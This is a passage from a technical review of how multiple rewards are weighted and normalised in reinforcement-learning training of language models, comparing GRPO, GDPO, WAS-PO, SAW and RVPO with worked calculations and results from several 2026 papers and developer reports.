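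Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues ran the other experiment, an ablation (a test that changes one part of a method), in *Two is better than one* (May 2026). They trained models without access to correct answers, rewarding each model for agreement among its own responses and for its confidence. When they combined the two rewards before normalising, accuracy fell and the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much effect on the update as the agreement reward. The rewards were again on very different scales.

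### Changing the weight on length

Liu and colleagues also tested whether developers can control the balance between rewards by changing the weights. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the two mathematics rewards, kept the weight on correctness at 1, and set the weight on length to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

Reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect. On AIME, the share of overlong responses changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 points with GDPO, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently increase it. The share clearly increased only at 0.25, on AIME with both methods and on an easier set of problems with GDPO.

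Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that keeping a response short is much easier than solving a hard problem. The models reached nearly the full length reward within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, while their accuracy temporarily fell. The researchers conclude that a developer must greatly reduce the weight on an easy reward to compensate.

A simpler explanation is that the developer may have expected too much from changing the length weight between 1 and 0.5. At equal weights, training with GRPO reduced the share of overlong responses on AIME from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent and accuracy from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent. The model gained 83.5 points on the length reward and lost 5.2 on correctness. If correctness has a weight of 1, that exchange raises the weighted sum whenever the weight on length is above about 0.06. All four length weights in the test were well above that, so a model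 that maximised the weighted sum would have kept most responses short in every case. This calculation compares only two policies, and uses test problems instead of training problems, but it suggests that the weights worked better than they seemed to.

Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward so that the model received it only when its answer was also correct. In general, a model receives this kind of conditional reward for one quality only if another reward has reached a threshold. The table shows the results on AIME with both weights equal to 1.

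| Training | Accuracy (%) | Responses over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the conditional reward, GDPO had the highest accuracy and still made most responses short. But its accuracy was only 2.3 points higher than the untrained model's, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam set.

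The effect of changing the weights also became more predictable. As the weight on length fell from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily with both methods and on both problem sets.

A small calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose that on each of three problems, long reasoning goes over the limit but raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. The last two columns give the breakpoint, which is the weight on length above which a short response has the higher expected reward.

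| Accuracy with short reasoning | Accuracy with long reasoning | Breakpoint, ordinary reward | Breakpoint, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 45% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.2 | 2 |

With the ordinary reward, a short response earns the weight *w* whether or not it is correct. On the first problem, a short response is worth 0.5 + *w* and a long one 0.7, so the breakpoint is 0.2. With the conditional reward, the short response is worth 0.5(1 + *w*), and the breakpoint doubles to 0.4. On the hardest problem, a short response would rarely earn the length reward, so the model reasons at length unless *w* is above 2.

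As *w* falls from 1 to 0.25, nothing changes under the ordinary reward. Under the conditional reward, the model switches to long reasoning on the second problem at 0.8 and on the first at 0.4. Because the model switches at different values of *w* on different problems, the weight has a gradual effect over the whole set.

The conditional reward therefore replaces the objective with one in which length counts for less on harder problems, rather than making the old weights work as intended. The new objective is probably closer to what the developer wanted, but some of the gain in accuracy must come from weaker pressure to be brief. A conditional reward also gives the model nothing to learn from on prompts where it never meets the condition.

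### How separate normalisation changes the objective

Separate normalisation changes the objective too, in a way that is easier to miss. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, worked out how in November 2026. Let $J_k(x)$ be the model's expected reward *k* on prompt *x*, and let $\sigma_k(x)$ be the standard deviation of that reward among its responses. An update multiplies each response's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability. On average, multiplying a reward by this gradient gives the gradient of the expected reward, and subtracting a constant first makes no difference. If the standard deviations count as fixed during a single update, the average updates on prompt *x* are proportional to

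$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\sum_k w_k\,\nabla J_k(x), \qquad\qquad \text{GDPO:}\quad \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\,\nabla J_k(x),$$

where σ(*x*) is the standard deviation of the weighted total.

For each prompt, GRPO divides every reward by the same number, which changes how much the prompt counts but keeps the ratios between the weights. GDPO divides each weight by a different number, which depends on the prompt and the model's current behaviour. GRPO therefore keeps the intended balance if the weights are meant to apply to the rewards as written, but GDPO comes closer if they are meant to apply to rewards that already have equal influence.

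For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is largest when half the responses earn it. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a prompt, of which eight are correct and one is too long. The standard deviations are 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length. GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, so length counts about twice as much as correctness when the weights are equal. If the overlong response is correct, GDPO gives it a lower advantage than a short wrong answer unless the weight on length is less than 0.48 times the weight on correctness. GRPO gives these two responses equal advantages when the weights are equal. With four responses, any nonzero standard deviation is 0.50 or 0.58, so dividing by it barely changes the balance between the rewards.

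In a large group, we can also say what GDPO maximises. If *p* is the probability of earning such a reward on a prompt, its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

GDPO acts as though each reward were worth 2 arcsin √*p* instead of *p*, where *p* is the share of responses that earn it. On this scale, raising the share of short responses from 89 to 99 per cent counts 2.4 times as much as raising the share of correct ones from 50 to 60 per cent. The formula is symmetric between success and failure, so rewards that the model almost never earns also gain influence.

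The effect can be much larger for a reward that varies continuously. In one of Olaleye and colleagues' tests, the length reward for acceptable responses ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76. When all four responses to a prompt were acceptable, GDPO scaled up these small differences until they counted as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would elsewhere.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) objects to GDPO for a similar reason. It argues that once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which separate normalisation amplifies. *SAW* therefore multiplies each normalised reward by that reward's original standard deviation over the batch, divided by its mean. This roughly replaces GDPO's division by the standard deviation with division by the mean, which resembles MORAL's divisor. The change improved GDPO's accuracy on tool use slightly,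 from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent with a small model and from 35.6 to 36.6 per cent with a larger one. Like MORAL's divisor, the mean depends on where a reward's zero is, so *SAW* has to shift any reward that can be negative before using it.

### Correlated rewards

Olaleye and colleagues mainly studied a different problem, which is that adding rewards that vary together counts their shared variation more than once. Conditional rewards make this worse, because if the model earns the format and length rewards only when its answer is correct, all three rewards rise and fall together. Their shared variation is then counted three times, so correctness may have more influence than its weight suggests.

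Their method, WAS-PO, transforms the normalised rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards, and applies the weights to those. With two rewards, this amounts to rescaling their sum and their difference to the same size. If the rewards nearly always agree, their difference hardly varies, so the method multiplies it by a large number. For weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the two normalised rewards become 2.94 and −2.01, and the model earns more by avoiding the second reward. For positive weights *a* > *b*, this reversal happens when the correlation exceeds

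$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55.

The reversal occurred in a test on school mathematics. The second reward, for format, required the answer to be both correct and in a set format. Over 500 training steps, accuracy kept rising but the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, because the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format. WAS-PO removed the double counting but trained the model against one of the developer's objectives.

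On tool use with three rewards, WAS-PO's weighted reward during training was 3.8 per cent higher than GDPO's. Its accuracy on new prompts was slightly lower (43.8 per cent compared with 44.6), but that difference could easily be due to chance. With four rewards, WAS-PO again did better in training, but its accuracy on new prompts was about 3 points lower. Correlation between rewards is a real complication, but WAS-PO doesn't seem worth using to address it.

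### Weights that cancel

When developers normalise each reward separately, they also have to apply the weights at the right moment. Multiplying a reward by *w* before normalising it multiplies both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation, so the weight disappears:

$$\frac{w r_j - \text{mean}(w r)}{\text{std}(w r)} = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

In *RVPO* (May 2026), Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra trained models to answer medical questions, using between 5 and 17 yes-or-no criteria for each question. The dataset gives essential criteria a weight of 1 and optional criteria a weight of 0.3. The weights were applied before normalisation, which cancelled them, so an optional criterion had as much influence as an essential one. The same happens with any reward that has a positive weight, not just yes-or-no criteria.

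They also tried applying the weights after normalisation, with one training run for each setting. GDPO's final score was 0.213, compared with 0.026 when the weights cancelled. A single run can't show how much of this large difference comes from the weights, especially because GDPO's final scores were unstable when the weights cancelled.

Montero and colleagues' own method, RVPO, replaces GDPO's sum with a rule that pays more attention to the rewards on which a response does worst. If $Z_k$ is the normalised value of reward *k* and there are *M* rewards, the advantage is

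$$-\frac1c \ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_k e^{-c Z_k}\Big).$$

When *c* is close to zero, the combined value is close to the average of the normalised rewards, and as *c* grows it approaches the lowest of them. Suppose one response has normalised rewards of 2 and −2, and another has 0 and 0. Their averages are equal, but with *c* = 1 the first response has a combined value of −1.33 and the second has 0. With the largest model tested, RVPO reached a best score of 0.254 on medical questions, averaged over five runs, compared with 0.207 for GDPO.

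For RVPO, the timing of the weights had the opposite effect. Its single run with cancelled weights ended at 0.204, and the three runs with weights applied after normalisation ended between 0 and 0.106. This may be because a small weight shrinks a very low value towards zero, so the rule no longer treats that criterion as a weakness. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

### GRPO and GDPO in other hands

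In three of these papers, researchers who developed neither GRPO nor GDPO compare the two. The table gives percentage accuracy for tool use and scores out of 100 for medical questions. The medical scores come from the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) in each run.

| Test | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olaleye and colleagues, tools, two rewards | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, tools, three rewards | 39.7 | 44.6 |
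| Olaleye and colleagues, tools, four rewards | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Montero and colleagues, tools, 1.5B model | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Montero and colleagues, tools, 3B model | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| He and colleagues, tools, 1.5B model | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues, tools, 3B model | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Montero and colleagues, medicine, 3B model | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Montero and colleagues, medicine, 7B model | 21.3 | 19.2 |
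| Montero and colleagues, medicine, 14B model | 23.2 | 20.7 |

GDPO is ahead in four rows and GRPO in six, mostly by small margins. GDPO's largest lead is in the second row, where GRPO's results varied widely between runs. GDPO was also at a disadvantage in the medical rows, because the weights cancelled out in GDPO but not in GRPO.

In Olaleye and colleagues' tests, GDPO reached a clearly higher training reward, by 7 per cent with three rewards and 13 per cent with four. But with four rewards, this didn't lead to better accuracy on new prompts. Normalising each reward separately seems to help a model satisfy all its rewards at once, which is useful only to the extent that the rewards measure what the developer cares about.

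### Problems that developers report

These experiments vary one or two choices and hold the rest fixed, so they can show that a method caused a difference. But they use models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most use two to four rewards. Developers' technical reports describe training with more rewards, for products that people use, and sometimes mention failures that a small experiment would not reveal. The reports are weaker evidence about causes, because developers change many things at once and have little reason to publish every comparison.

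*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns images of document pages into text. Its reward has 34 terms, covering features such as the contents of table cells, the values in charts and the use of bold type. Twelve are penalties, which are zero unless the model makes a particular mistake.

The team found that fixed weights did not keep the terms in balance. In one training run on the combined reward, within ten steps the formatting term became the largest influence on the ranking of responses. The table term's influence fell by half, and the model got worse at tables.

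They then tried normalising each reward separately, which failed because of the penalties. The model wrote 12 versions of each page. If one version incurs a penalty and the other 11 don't, normalisation puts that version more than three standard deviations below the average, whether the penalty is 1 or 0.01. A rare and minor mistake can therefore outweigh the quality of the whole transcription. In this run, the model avoided the penalty for excessive formatting by removing all formatting, and its overall score fell.

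The team's final approach uses hand-tuned weights and a safeguard that does roughly the opposite of GDPO. When the versions of a page hardly differ on some group of terms, the safeguard reduces that group's weight by up to 70 per cent. For a group with a typical standard deviation of 0.02, GDPO's division would multiply the weight by 50, while the safeguard multiplies it by 0.4. The team also designed a normalisation that leaves out the penalties, but they have tested it only on stored responses and did not train the model with it.

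Rangapur and colleagues found another problem with weights that must sum to one. They sorted the 34 terms into 16 groups and divided each group's weight by the total. When they split one group in two, every other group's share fell, and giving the term for mathematical formulas its own group cut its effective weight to a quarter.

Under standard GRPO, the harm comes from the change in the ratios between the weights. Dividing by the total can't cause it, because GRPO ignores any factor that all the rewards share. If four groups each have a weight of 1 and a developer splits one of them into two groups with weights of 1, the split objective counts twice as much as each of the others. To keep the old balance, the developer has to divide the old weight between the new groups.

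OCRia-1 scored 0.87 on a document-parsing benchmark where the next-best system scored 0.75. This result gives little evidence about the choice of reward weights, since the team attributes the model's performance mainly to its training data. The team also averaged the parameters of several trained versions with different strengths, so the reward weights did not alone determine the final balance.

A team at Alibaba kept the combined reward for a different reason. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report from September, describes a model that carries out tasks on a phone. Its main reward is 1 for completing the task, and when most attempts at a task succeed, the model also pays a small penalty for wasted effort. The team noticed that this small weight disappears under GRPO if every attempt succeeds. If $e_j$ is the wasted effort in attempt *j* and λ is its weight, the reward is $1 - \lambda e_j$,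 and the advantage is

$$\frac{-\lambda\,(e_j - \bar e)}{\lambda\,\sigma_e} = -\frac{e_j-\bar e}{\sigma_e}.$$

Saving a little effort on an easy task then counts as much as the difference between success and failure on a harder one. The same cancellation would occur in Liu and colleagues' mathematics test on any prompt where the answers were all correct or all wrong. This might partly explain why changing the weight on length had little effect with GRPO, although their sampling method usually discards such prompts.

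GDPO avoids this cancellation because it applies the weight after dividing. But the team rejected it, arguing that separate divisors change the effective weights and can change which attempt ranks highest. They instead set a minimum for GRPO's divisor, based on the success rate at which the efficiency penalty begins. Suppose that rate is 90 per cent, so the minimum is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If λ is 0.1 and wasted effort has a standard deviation of 0.2, the advantages have a standard deviation of about 0.07 instead of 1, and halving λ halves the advantages.

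The weights still change during training. The reward for a task depends on how often the model currently succeeds at it, and another language model periodically adjusts the weights and thresholds within set limits. There is therefore no single weighted sum to compare with the result.

Another option is to fix the rewards' scales and adjust only the weights. In *Quark Medical Alignment* (February 2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues describe a medical assistant trained with rewards for correctness, usefulness, expert criteria, user feedback and format. They normalise each reward with fixed reference statistics, so its divisor doesn't shrink as the model masters it. They adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to difficult or risky objectives and less to rewards that repeat information from others.

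One of their tests shows how much the choice of rewards can matter even after normalisation. Training with the normalised rewards raised an honesty score from 0.77 to 0.83 and the average response length from 425 to 573. When the team added a reward learned from users' likes and dislikes, the average length fell to 412, but the honesty score also fell, to 0.78, losing most of its gain. Because the weights changed during training, we can't infer from these figures how much honesty the developers were willing to give up for shorter answers.
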